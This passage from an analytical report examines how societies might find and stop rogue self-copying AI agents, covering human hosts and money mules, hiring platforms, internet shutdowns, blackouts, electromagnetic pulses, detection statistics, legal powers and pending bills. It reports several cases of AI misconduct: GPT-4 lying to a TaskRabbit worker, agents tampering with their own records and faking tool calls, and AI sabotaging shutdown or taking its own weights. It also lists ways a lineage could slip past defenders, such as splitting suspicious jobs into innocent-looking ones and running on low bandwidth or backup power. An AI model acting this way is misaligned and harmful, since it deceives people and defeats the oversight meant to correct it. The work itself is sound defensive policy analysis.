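The deal was much worse for Knoot. Besides going to prison, he had to forfeit the $15,100 and pay the same amount again in restitution. Suppose a potential host would pay $100,000 to avoid 18 months in prison. Conviction would then cost him about $130,000, compared with $14,000 a year in fees, so the work is worth it only if he thinks the annual risk of conviction is below 11%. He may well think so, because the FBI searched Knoot's home in August 2023 but he wasn't sentenced until May 2026, so other hosts saw few consequences for almost three years.

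The Wangs ran a larger operation. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other hosts, who together kept hundreds of computers in their homes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The two men also created shell companies, whose bank accounts received millions of dollars. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, Lyngaas (2026) quotes a security researcher who says these networks increasingly rely on American LLCs. He adds that staffing agencies often vouch for the workers without knowing who they are. A company with a cooperative human owner would be simpler for a lineage than an LLC without members, and this arrangement already works for criminals.

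The FBI has raided more laptop farms each time but found fewer devices at each one. According to The Record, searches of eight locations in October 2024 found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, and 21 searches in June 2025 found about 137 laptops. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 laptops and other devices. The average fell from about nine devices per site to under five. The organisers may be spreading their laptops across more hosts, though the agencies didn't count the same kinds of device each time.

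iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the latest disruption to be short-lived. The schemes have certainly been resilient. Fortune cites a count by CrowdStrike in which intrusions into companies rose 220% in 12 months, although better detection could account for some of that.

Greig describes an FBI warning from October 2026 that North Korean organisers now pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs, sit interviews and even do the work. They also pay Americans to appear on camera, post packages, give fingerprints and take urine tests. Tougher checks seem to have made the schemes more dependent on people, but each person may do only a small part of the job and know little about the rest.

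A lineage would have some advantages over North Korea. Its hosts could live in almost any country, whereas North Korean workers who pretend to be American need American addresses. North Korea's hosts also deceived employers and helped a country under sanctions, but someone who keeps a server at home for a lineage that does honest work may not be breaking any law.

### What enforcement has done to money mules

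Money mules are a second useful comparison, because a lineage may need somebody's bank account to pay for electricity or rent. European police and banks run an annual operation against mules. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* gives the 2023 results, and the federation published similar figures for 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
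|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These numbers depend partly on how hard police looked, so they don't show whether muling became more or less common. Police want to catch recruiters because arresting one might stop dozens of mules. In 2021 they identified 57 mules for each recruiter, and in 2023 they identified 23. Arresting recruiters would work less well against a lineage, because its agents could do the recruiting themselves and any copy could take over from one that defenders had shut down.

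American agencies rely mainly on warnings. In their 2024 campaign, they sent about 2,970 letters telling people that they were helping fraudsters, and charged just over 20 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*. In an earlier campaign, they sent over 4,000 letters and charged more than 25 people, according to the department.

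In a rare study of money mules themselves, Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 208 people in Britain who had said they would be willing to move money in hypothetical situations. Of these, 99 had actually done it. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, all of whom had been unaware of the crime. The sample is too small and unusual to represent mules in general.

People the mules knew, online or offline, requested about 80% of the reported muling. Trust mattered more than money, and many mules thought they were doing a favour. A lineage would therefore find it harder to recruit strangers than people who already trusted it, perhaps after months of friendly conversation.

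These mules were typically involved for less than a month, and 36% of the activities were one-off transfers. That may be enough for a fraudster who needs to move a single payment, but a lineage needs someone who will keep paying the electricity bill month after month. It would have to keep finding new account holders or give somebody a reason to stay.

### Platforms where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. People list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent can search the list, book someone through a software interface and pay in cryptocurrency. In the first weeks, far more people signed up to work than there were agents to hire them, so the platform is stronger evidence of people's willingness to work for agents than of agents' demand for their work.

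Such a platform is easy to monitor because it can see the task, the customer's account and the worker. It could ask customers to name a legally responsible person before they request certain jobs, such as receiving a server, opening an account or collecting cash. An agent hiring someone only to photograph a shop window wouldn't need to name anyone.

Instead of using a special platform, a lineage can advertise on an ordinary job site, where nobody expects the customer to be an AI. It can also divide a suspicious job into several innocent-looking ones. For example, one person could receive a parcel, another move it and a third plug in what it contains. Closing RentAHuman would probably push agents towards sites that keep less useful records.

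### Helpers who don't know their customer is an AI

A test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023 showed how easily a model can mislead a helper. A tester let the model message a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

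People also work for human criminals without meeting them. In October 2026, Latvian police arrested a courier who collected cash from fraud victims. He told police that he had accepted a job at a foreign company and had never met his employer, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). All his instructions came by phone or messaging app, so he would have had no way to tell whether a person or an AI agent was sending them.

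A video call is no longer much protection, since AI can generate a convincing face and voice. Even companies with personnel departments have failed to spot false identities, and the Wangs' scheme alone placed North Korean workers at more than 100 American companies. Someone who takes a $40 errand can't reasonably be expected to do better.

Lawful AI agents also hire people, so learning that a customer is an AI wouldn't tell a helper whether the job is legitimate. The helper would learn more by asking who is legally responsible for the customer and checking with that person through contact details found independently. Identifiers for agents could eventually make this check quicker. For now, a helper has good reason to be suspicious if a customer has a $240,000 server delivered to the helper's home and can't name anyone responsible.

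### Liability, rewards and warnings

Prosecutors can already charge people who use false documents, launder criminal money or knowingly help with fraud. They would find it harder to charge someone who merely rents a room to a lineage. A new law could make it a crime to knowingly keep a rogue lineage running after the authorities have identified it. The word "knowingly" would protect people the lineage had deceived, but it would also make cases harder to prove.

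Prosecutors already face this problem with money mules. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, notes that it can be hard to prove a mule knew about the fraud, and describes responses that escalate from letters to civil actions to prosecution. A warning letter is useful partly because a recipient who carries on afterwards can't easily claim to have been deceived. British police told Jeffreson and colleagues that "cease and desist" notices work well for people with limited involvement.

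Owners who profit from a lineage are easier to deal with because they have something to lose. Liability for the damage it does would give them a reason to keep a way of shutting it down, or not to start it. Liability won't deter a sympathiser who expects to go to prison for the cause.

A general duty to report suspicious customers would produce mostly useless reports, since few people know what a lineage looks like. A narrower duty would make more sense for businesses that often see the relevant jobs. Dealers, for example, could report buyers who want a whole server delivered to a home and refuse to say who will be responsible for it.

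Informants could be especially useful because they know where the machines are, which payment and electricity records may not reveal. The US State Department offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts North Korea's finances, but a lineage's host might accept far less. A host earning $270 a week, as Knoot did, would make $28,000 from two more years of hosting. A reward of $50,000 with immunity from prosecution would be worth more than that. The authorities could cover the reward by selling the seized server if it fetched a quarter of its $240,000 price.

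Rewards could also lead people to start a copy in order to report it, so the authorities would have to refuse payment to anyone who had set one up. Informants may need protection. Greig reports that North Koreans have hired people in the United States to threaten laptop hosts in person, and a lineage with money could do the same.

The evidence on public warnings is mixed. In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda studied a mass message that a large Danish bank sent to customers over 40, and found no significant effect on fraud in any of their statistical models. More personal warnings seem to work better. The paper also describes an American experiment in which volunteers phoned 895 people who had already been victims of fraud. When the researchers tried a mock fraud on them two or four weeks later, those who had been warned were less likely to fall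 for it, though the effect of one type of warning appeared to fade.

Those studies concern victims, and helpers may react differently. *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters* (2020) tested emails on people who were committing fraud. Those who received a deterrent message replied less often than those who received other messages, and their replies were shorter. This suggests a direct warning can make even knowing offenders more cautious, at least briefly.

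Defenders would probably do best to show warnings when people are deciding whether to agree. A freelance platform could show one when a customer asks somebody to receive computers or lend an account, and a bank could show one when a new payee asks an account holder to forward money. In the British survey, 53% of respondents had never heard the term "money muling" or didn't know what it meant, so a warning should describe the request in plain words.

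### The cost to migrants, people without papers and anonymous speakers

Heavy-handed enforcement would hurt many people whom criminals have already exploited. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a group that brought women from war-torn parts of Ukraine to Spain, went with them to open bank accounts and then sent them home. Police identified 55 victims and dealt with 153 accounts in 11 countries. Spain has granted temporary protection to more than 200,000 Ukrainians. If banks had refused accounts to all of them, more than 3,600 people would have been shut out for every victim identified.

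Closing a person's account can also do lasting damage. Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed former mules, some of whom had lost their accounts and received fraud markers, which made it harder to find work and housing. Professionals who work with mules warned that this can push people further into crime. People deceived into helping a lineage should be able to report it through an anonymous helpline without automatically losing their bank accounts.

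Strict identity checks also exclude ordinary people. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. If every cloud company and freelance platform demanded a passport, these people would lose access to work and services, while a lineage could pay someone with a passport to complete the check for it.

The same checks could expose people who publish anonymously, such as a government critic who rents a small server for a blog. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement. The court found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

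Limiting identity checks to customers who rent whole eight-GPU servers would avoid much of this harm, because a blog needs only a server that costs a few dollars a month.

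## Cutting everyone off: internet shutdowns, blackouts and electromagnetic pulses

Defenders can freeze a wallet, seize a server or question a host only after finding it. If a lineage were causing a catastrophe and spreading faster than anyone could trace it, governments might consider measures that affect everyone, such as shutting down the internet or the power grid.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such measures: a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, and AI tools that attack the rogue AI. Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, chose options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could possibly carry out alone at short notice. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer had noticed people proposing such drastic measures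 without asking whether they would work.

Vermeer's paper considers only an extreme case, in which the AI is spreading worldwide and is likely to do catastrophic harm very soon. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise in which participants faced a similar scenario. Vermeer also assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers, but a lineage that needs people to replace its chips can't do so for long. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre, which do much less harm if defenders know where to look.

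An indiscriminate measure costs the same whether or not it works. If it costs C and has a probability p of preventing a loss L, it is worthwhile only if

pL > C

and no cheaper measure would do the job. For example, a $10 billion shutdown with a one-in-ten chance of success makes sense only against a threat of more than $100 billion. A thousand agents that each earn $200 a week by writing blog posts come nowhere near that.

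### Three ways to shut down the internet

The internet consists of many thousands of separately owned networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the addresses they can reach to one another. A small group of very large networks, the Tier 1 providers, connects most of the others. If the Tier 1 providers all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

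The US government would struggle to arrange this, because most Tier 1 providers are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. Traffic could also be rerouted through smaller networks, and Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might set up such routes itself. A more secure version of BGP relies on a few central authorities, which would make a shutdown easier, but few networks use it. In an unrepresentative survey from 2022, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested it.

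Governments could instead target the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into IP addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have fewer people to persuade. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store the same records. Most lookups would keep working for hours and fail only after about a day. Most people would then be stuck, but an agent could carry on with a list of IP addresses, since DNS is what Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem".

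The third method is to disconnect the cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the data sent between continents, and networks exchange much of their traffic in shared buildings called internet exchange points. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, and big companies have private links that bypass the exchanges. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites would still work.

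Disrupting most internet traffic may not disrupt most agents, because they need little bandwidth. Suppose the damage slows a lineage's connection from one gigabit a second to ten megabits a second. Sending 500 GB of weights would then take 4.6 days instead of 67 minutes, but an agent's messages would still arrive almost instantly. At that speed, each copy could send weights for at most 0.22 new copies a day, still about twice the spawn rate of 0.10 in the earlier example. The slowdown would hold back only a lineage that was spreading faster than this limit.

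Even a complete shutdown would contain the lineage without removing it, and defenders would have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet.

### What national shutdowns cost

A shutdown is much easier in a country whose international traffic passes through a few gateways. Iran cut itself off twice in 2026, from January 8 to 25 and from the end of February to May 26. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the state company that runs the main gateway discarded traffic while still announcing most of the country's routes. The number of Iranian machines visible from outside the country fell to about 1% of normal.

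| Shutdown | Estimated cost | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2025 | $19.7 billion | 212 shutdowns in 28 countries, including blocks on social media |
| Iran, January 2026 | Over $780 million | Direct losses from the full blackout |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | $3.29 billion | Direct losses over 88 days |
| The same shutdown | $6.2–7.0 billion | Direct and indirect losses |

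Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* gives the worldwide figure and attributes $11.9 billion of it to Russia. An analyst gave the January figure in Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026). The last two figures are in Iran International's *اینترنت، معیشت و میلیاردها دلار زیان؛ روایت ۸۸ روز خاموشی*. The lower is from the monitoring group NetBlocks, and the higher uses an estimate of $70–80 million a day by Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce.

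All of these figures except Kolahi's come from the same NetBlocks model, which estimates the damage from general economic statistics rather than measuring it. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) gives an interim total averaging about $37 million a day. The average was the same after 88 days, although one would expect the daily loss to change as some businesses adapted and others ran out of savings.

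Iran's telecommunications minister put the daily cost to the core of the digital economy at $35 million, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, so the model may be about right for direct losses. But the Internet Society, a nonprofit that uses a different method, estimates that a one-day shutdown in Italy would cost almost $5 million, even though Italy's economy is several times the size of Iran's.

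The losses, whatever their total, fell heavily on people with little money to spare. Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 employees of small internet-dependent businesses might lose their jobs. Some small firms lost up to 90% of their income, though the war with the United States and Israel must have caused part of this.

A shutdown can also hide what a government does to its own people. Iran's shutdown came during a crackdown on protesters in January, and the authorities themselves reported more than 3,000 deaths, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*.

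Assuming that losses grow in proportion to the economy and that the world economy is 300 times the size of Iran's, a global shutdown would cost about $11 billion a day. This estimate is probably far too low, because Iran kept part of its domestic network running, while a global shutdown might leave every country without a working domestic network.

### Whether computers inside Iran kept working

Iran has spent years building the National Information Network, which connects users within the country even when the gateways are closed. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka call it the foundation for long shutdowns, because government and other critical services can keep running on it. They measured only from outside, so they couldn't test how well it worked.

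Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, report that the government first cut the domestic network and landlines as well as access to foreign sites. It later restored phone calls, text messages and much of the domestic bandwidth, before most people regained unrestricted access to foreign sites. Even a government determined to isolate its citizens seems to have found a complete shutdown too damaging to keep up.

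Some computers in Iran could evidently still reach the outside world during the second shutdown, when international traffic was below 1% of its earlier level for nearly the entire period. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of normal near the start to over 75% by the end. The figures don't show who was making the payments, and a few well-connected companies could account for many of them. But a payment uses very little data, so a lineage might still be able to pay its bills through a connection too slow for almost anything else.

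Exemptions keep some connections open during a shutdown. Iran let favoured institutions and companies stay online, and later sold access to business owners and academics through a scheme called Internet Pro. Any government would have to exempt the people who run hospitals and power grids, and a copy of the AI on an exempt network would stay online too. Copies that lost their foreign connection could still spread over the domestic network.

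Suppose, generously, that a worldwide shutdown stops all copying for 20 days while defenders keep disabling 6% of the remaining copies a day, as in the earlier example. The population falls by 70%. Once the internet is back and the population is again growing by 4% a day, the lineage needs 30 days to recover. But defenders also use the internet to trace payments and contact hosts. If the shutdown halves their takedown rate, the population falls by only 45% and recovers in 15 days.

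### What a regional blackout costs

Satellite internet could tempt governments to cut electricity as well. Starlink, the largest such service, connects users through a dish that doesn't depend on a country's own networks. On September 30, 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, warned that if Starlink kept spreading, "in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity", according to Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook* (2026).

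This may have been a bluff. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, interprets it as an attempt to discourage people from buying dishes, since a blackout would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while dishes with batteries or generators might stay online. Iran has other ways to interfere. It says it disabled Starlink terminals during the January protests, though it didn't explain how.

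Economists price blackouts with the value of lost load, which is the damage done when customers don't get a unit of electricity they wanted. The consultancy Brattle estimated in 2024 that it was about $35,000 per megawatt-hour in Texas, roughly 200 times what a household pays for the electricity. If V is this value, P the power cut off in megawatts and t the number of hours, a blackout costs

VPt

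A region that normally uses 10,000 megawatts would lose $8.4 billion in one day.

During a winter storm in February 2021, many power stations in Texas failed, and the grid operator deliberately disconnected customers for about 70 hours to save the rest of the grid. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. If they had stayed at that level throughout, the value-of-lost-load formula would give a cost of $49 billion, so its estimate for the actual cuts is lower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited early estimates of $80–130 billion for the storm and the outage together, including damage such as burst pipes. The formula also leaves out the 246 deaths the state counted, most of them from hypothermia.

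At $5,000 a visit, $49 billion would pay for almost ten million inspections of suspicious buildings. Unless time was extremely short, inspections would be a far better use of the money.

A regional blackout also leaves copies elsewhere untouched. Frances reports in *Iran Bitcoin Hashrate Drops 77% Over the Past Quarter Amid Conflict* that bitcoin mining in Iran fell by about 77% in a quarter after American and Israeli strikes disrupted the power supply, with an estimated 427,000 machines going offline. The internet shutdown may have contributed, since miners need a connection as well as power. The loss was less than 1% of the world's mining capacity, and the bitcoin network kept working as before.

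### Who lasts longer without power

A lineage needs far less electricity than the services around it, so it can store enough for much longer.

| User | Backup | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server | One home battery | 78 minutes |
| Desktop with one gaming card | One home battery | 27 hours |
| Eight-GPU server | Generator with 1,000 litres of diesel | 13 days |
| Mobile phone mast | Batteries | Often a few hours |
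| Hospital | Generators | Often a few days without a delivery |

American hospitals generally have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, though they don't have to keep enough fuel on site to last that long. A hospital that draws one megawatt would burn about 29,000 litres of diesel in that time, enough to run the lineage's server for over a year.

Payments would probably fail well before hospitals did. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, hospitals switched to generators, but many shops could take only cash, and mobile service got worse as the masts' batteries ran down. A lineage would lose income in such a blackout, but it could survive that more easily than a shopkeeper because it doesn't need to buy food.

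Unlike a hospital, a lineage can shut down for a month and resume afterwards. A blackout therefore achieves little unless defenders find and remove the machines before the power returns. They wouldn't need a blackout if they already knew where the machines were, and during one they would have to search without traffic lights, phones or working petrol pumps.

An internet shutdown without a blackout favours defenders slightly more. A lineage with power but no connection can't sell its work, so it will eventually fall behind on its bills. But power companies usually bill monthly, so a shutdown of a few weeks might end before anyone cut off the lineage's power. Ordinary businesses would also be running out of money during the shutdown.

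### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a huge area without the blast reaching the ground. The first part of the pulse is brief and intense, and creates high voltages in wires. A later, slower part can damage long power lines and the equipment connected to them.

The field from the first part of the pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. The voltage it creates in a short wire is roughly the field multiplied by the wire's length, so one centimetre of wire can get about 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. Above a certain yield, a larger weapon hardly increases the field.

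A building with windowless metal walls would reduce the pulse's field tenfold, leaving 50 volts in the same wire, and concrete or masonry also gives some protection. Many devices contain protection against static electricity, which may help too. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off.

Each burst would also be near full strength over only a small part of the area it affects. Vermeer estimates that a weapon detonated below 100 km could affect over a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States (about 8 million square kilometres) at that level would take 80 bursts if none overlapped. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100, and about 150 for a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would have to recover between bursts, and how long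 that takes is unknown.

An electromagnetic pulse might do more harm to the defenders than to the lineage. The buildings of large data centres would often shield their servers well, while power lines run for hundreds of kilometres in the open. A lineage with a shielded server and its own generator could survive with less damage than the people looking for it. Vermeer warns that people would lose the computers, communications and electricity they needed to fight it.

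Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. Dozens of American warheads exploding over their territory would look to them like the start of a nuclear war, and a hurried explanation about a rogue AI might not convince them. Vermeer thinks a pulse could make sense only if it reliably disabled the AI, enough suitable weapons were available, it harmed the AI more than humanity, and nobody struck back. A government is unlikely to be confident of all four during a crisis.

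### Hunting tools and planning ahead

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with software. One kind of tool would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and take up their computing power, while another would find the AI and delete it. Governments could give the second kind data centres to run on, which might be a decisive advantage over an AI that had to find its own hardware. But a tool independent enough to defeat the AI might also be hard to control, and it would have to break into many innocent people's computers. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

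The paper concludes that existing tools probably couldn't defeat an AI that had already spread worldwide. It therefore strongly emphasizes prevention and agreeing on plans with other countries and companies before a crisis. With such plans, governments could combine many local and national measures instead of relying on a single drastic one.

The main danger of preparing for a shutdown is that governments will use the preparations for other purposes. Top10VPN found that the most common reason for shutdowns in 2025 was controlling information, and a government with a well-rehearsed procedure for cutting off a rogue AI could easily use it against protesters. A law could require court approval and an automatic end date, but the governments most likely to abuse a shutdown are the least likely to obey such a law.

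Planning for brief, local shutdowns would be less dangerous. Jordan used to block messaging apps to stop cheating in exams. In 2025 it limited each disruption to 90 minutes and to a few phone masts near exam centres, and the cost was too small for Top10VPN to include. A similar plan for AI could list the links to cut around a compromised network and the services that must stay connected, and give the people in charge a way to reach one another without the internet.

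Other preparations would be useful even if no government ever cut anyone off. A week's diesel for the one-megawatt hospital is about 50,000 litres, and the hospital would need it just as much after an ordinary storm.

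## Finding a target, gaining authority to act, and how lineages adapt

Because shutdowns and blackouts do so much harm, defenders would almost always prefer to act against particular wallets, machines and people. They first have to connect these to the lineage, and then somebody needs the authority to act. Meanwhile the lineage keeps copying itself, and the hardest copies to find make up a growing share of it.

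### Connecting a wallet, a machine and a person

A payment can link a wallet to a hosting company, and a delivery record can link a server to the person who signed for it. Neither proves that an AI is in charge, and an agent running on the server may be a lawful assistant. To show that the agent belongs to a lineage, investigators need something the copies share, such as a signing key, a memory file or the wallet that paid for their first week of hosting. They may not find this until they seize a machine or a hosting company lets them examine one.

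Rogue agents are easier to find when they commit crimes, because victims complain. A contributor to the online discussion *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* thinks police cybercrime units will have to do part of the work, but expects agents that earn money lawfully to be much harder to detect.

Investigators also can't trust everything they find. ITWeb reports that about one in five of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident researched how to tamper with their own records, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained faked tool calls. The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and still had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they described those agents as often unreliable. People investigating a rogue lineage might have only a seized disk and no company to explain its contents.

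### Combining weak signals

Copies of a lineage are rare, so even a good test mostly flags innocent people, as in the earlier example of a hosting company with a million customers. Combining tests can help a lot. Suppose a search covers a million sites, 100 of which host copies, and each test again flags 90% of those sites and 1% of the others.

A positive result multiplies the odds that a site is real by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so one positive result raises them only to about 1 to 111. If the tests err independently, a second positive result from a test of the same quality raises the odds to nearly even, and a third raises them to 73 to 1.

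| Rule for flagging a site | Real sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two tests are both positive | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three tests are all positive | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| At least two of three tests are positive | 97 | 298 | 25% |

The best rule depends on what defenders plan to do with the list. An investigator looking for leads should accept two positive results out of three, because that rule misses only three real sites. Someone about to seize servers should require three positive results.

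Tests are rarely independent, though, and the refrigerated warehouse mentioned earlier could fail two at once. If 20% of the innocent sites that fail one test also fail the second, about 2,000 innocent sites will fail both, and only 4% of the sites that fail both will be real targets. Checking a payment record and a delivery record is better than taking two measurements of the same building.

Starting from a confirmed copy also helps defenders. Suppose its payments lead to a host with 1,000 customers, five of whom are other copies. A single test would flag four or five copies and about ten innocent customers, so nearly a third of those flagged would be copies. The other 999,000 people in the earlier example would also keep their privacy. The first confirmed copy may therefore help defenders far more than the hundredth.

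### How attribution changed decisions in RAND's exercise

Governments may have to respond to an attack before they know whether an AI is behind it. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise put participants in that position. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Everyone in the last session was an official.

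Each session lasted two hours. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The participants first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world, and had begun to take over factories.

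Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted military moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. For a terrorist attack they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and for a rogue AI they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its deep cooperation at the same time.

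Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down only those. They noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Fear of further attacks made participants more willing to take aggressive and disruptive measures, so a slow investigation could lead to a worse response even if it eventually identified who was responsible.

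In two of the sessions, participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Four discussions can't show which response would work, and the scenario was designed to make attribution difficult. Nobody would mistake a lineage that sells blog posts for a Chinese attack, but officials might not have enough reason to meet about it.

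### Who can act when nobody operates the agent

ITWeb points out that existing law deals with AI by finding whoever deployed it. The EU's AI Act and product liability rules both depend on identifying a responsible party, which an agent that funds and copies itself may not have. ITWeb concludes that no regulation in force addresses such an agent.

Some older law is useful against rogue AIs because it applies to property and doesn't require a defendant. American prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against a server or money if they can connect it to a crime. A judge can issue a search warrant for a building without knowing who committed the crime. An AI isn't a legal person, so it couldn't contest the forfeiture, although a human who owned the server could.

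These powers generally depend on a crime. Police have plenty of grounds to act against a lineage that runs stolen weights or hijacks computers, but they may have none against one that runs an open-weight model, sells honest work and pays its bills.

| Action | Who can take it | If the agent pays its bills and breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a server account | The host | Usually possible under the host's terms of service |
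| Freezing stablecoins | The issuer | Possible if the issuer chooses to act, but difficult for a court to order |
| Seizing a server | Police, usually with a warrant | Probably no grounds |
| Cutting off electricity | The power company | Probably no grounds |
| Cutting off the internet connection | The internet provider | Possible if the contract allows it |

Private companies therefore have more freedom than police to act against a well-behaved lineage, but less reason to. A host responds quickly when a customer doesn't pay. It may ignore a stranger who says a paying customer is a rogue AI, at least until the claim threatens its reputation or its relationship with a payment company.

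Sanctions may not get around the lack of a crime. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it sanctioned some of the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The court decided that these programs weren't property because nobody could own or change them. An agent's coins and servers clearly are property, but the main US sanctions law also requires a foreign country or person to have an interest in them, which would be hard to show for an agent without an owner.

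A new law could let a court identify a particular lineage and order hosts, stablecoin issuers and utilities to stop serving it. Defenders would then have to prove that a wallet, server or copy is connected to the lineage, but not that every copy committed a separate crime. The order would need an expiry date and a quick appeal for people whose wallet or server was included by mistake.

### Bills in Congress and a channel to China

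Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would let the US secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system that had sabotaged a shutdown instruction or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage would also justify an order. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

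The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only companies that operate a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. Orders under the bill go to "the covered entity at issue". A lineage with its own weights isn't such a company, and the small host that rents it a server almost certainly isn't one either. The orders would still be useful against copies that buy access to a large company's model, and they might stop some agents before they escaped, but they couldn't recover weights that had already left.

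It is also unclear how quickly companies could obey. Stephen Casper, who studies AI governance at the Harvard Kennedy School, said he didn't think any AI companies were publicly known to have done the equivalent of a fire drill, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt AI systems almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims of a lineage with no operator might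 then be able to sue the developer, though this would help little if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, deals more directly with finding agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would ask NIST, the government's standards institute, to develop ways for organisations to discover agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidance could help careful hosts, though careless ones could probably ignore it.

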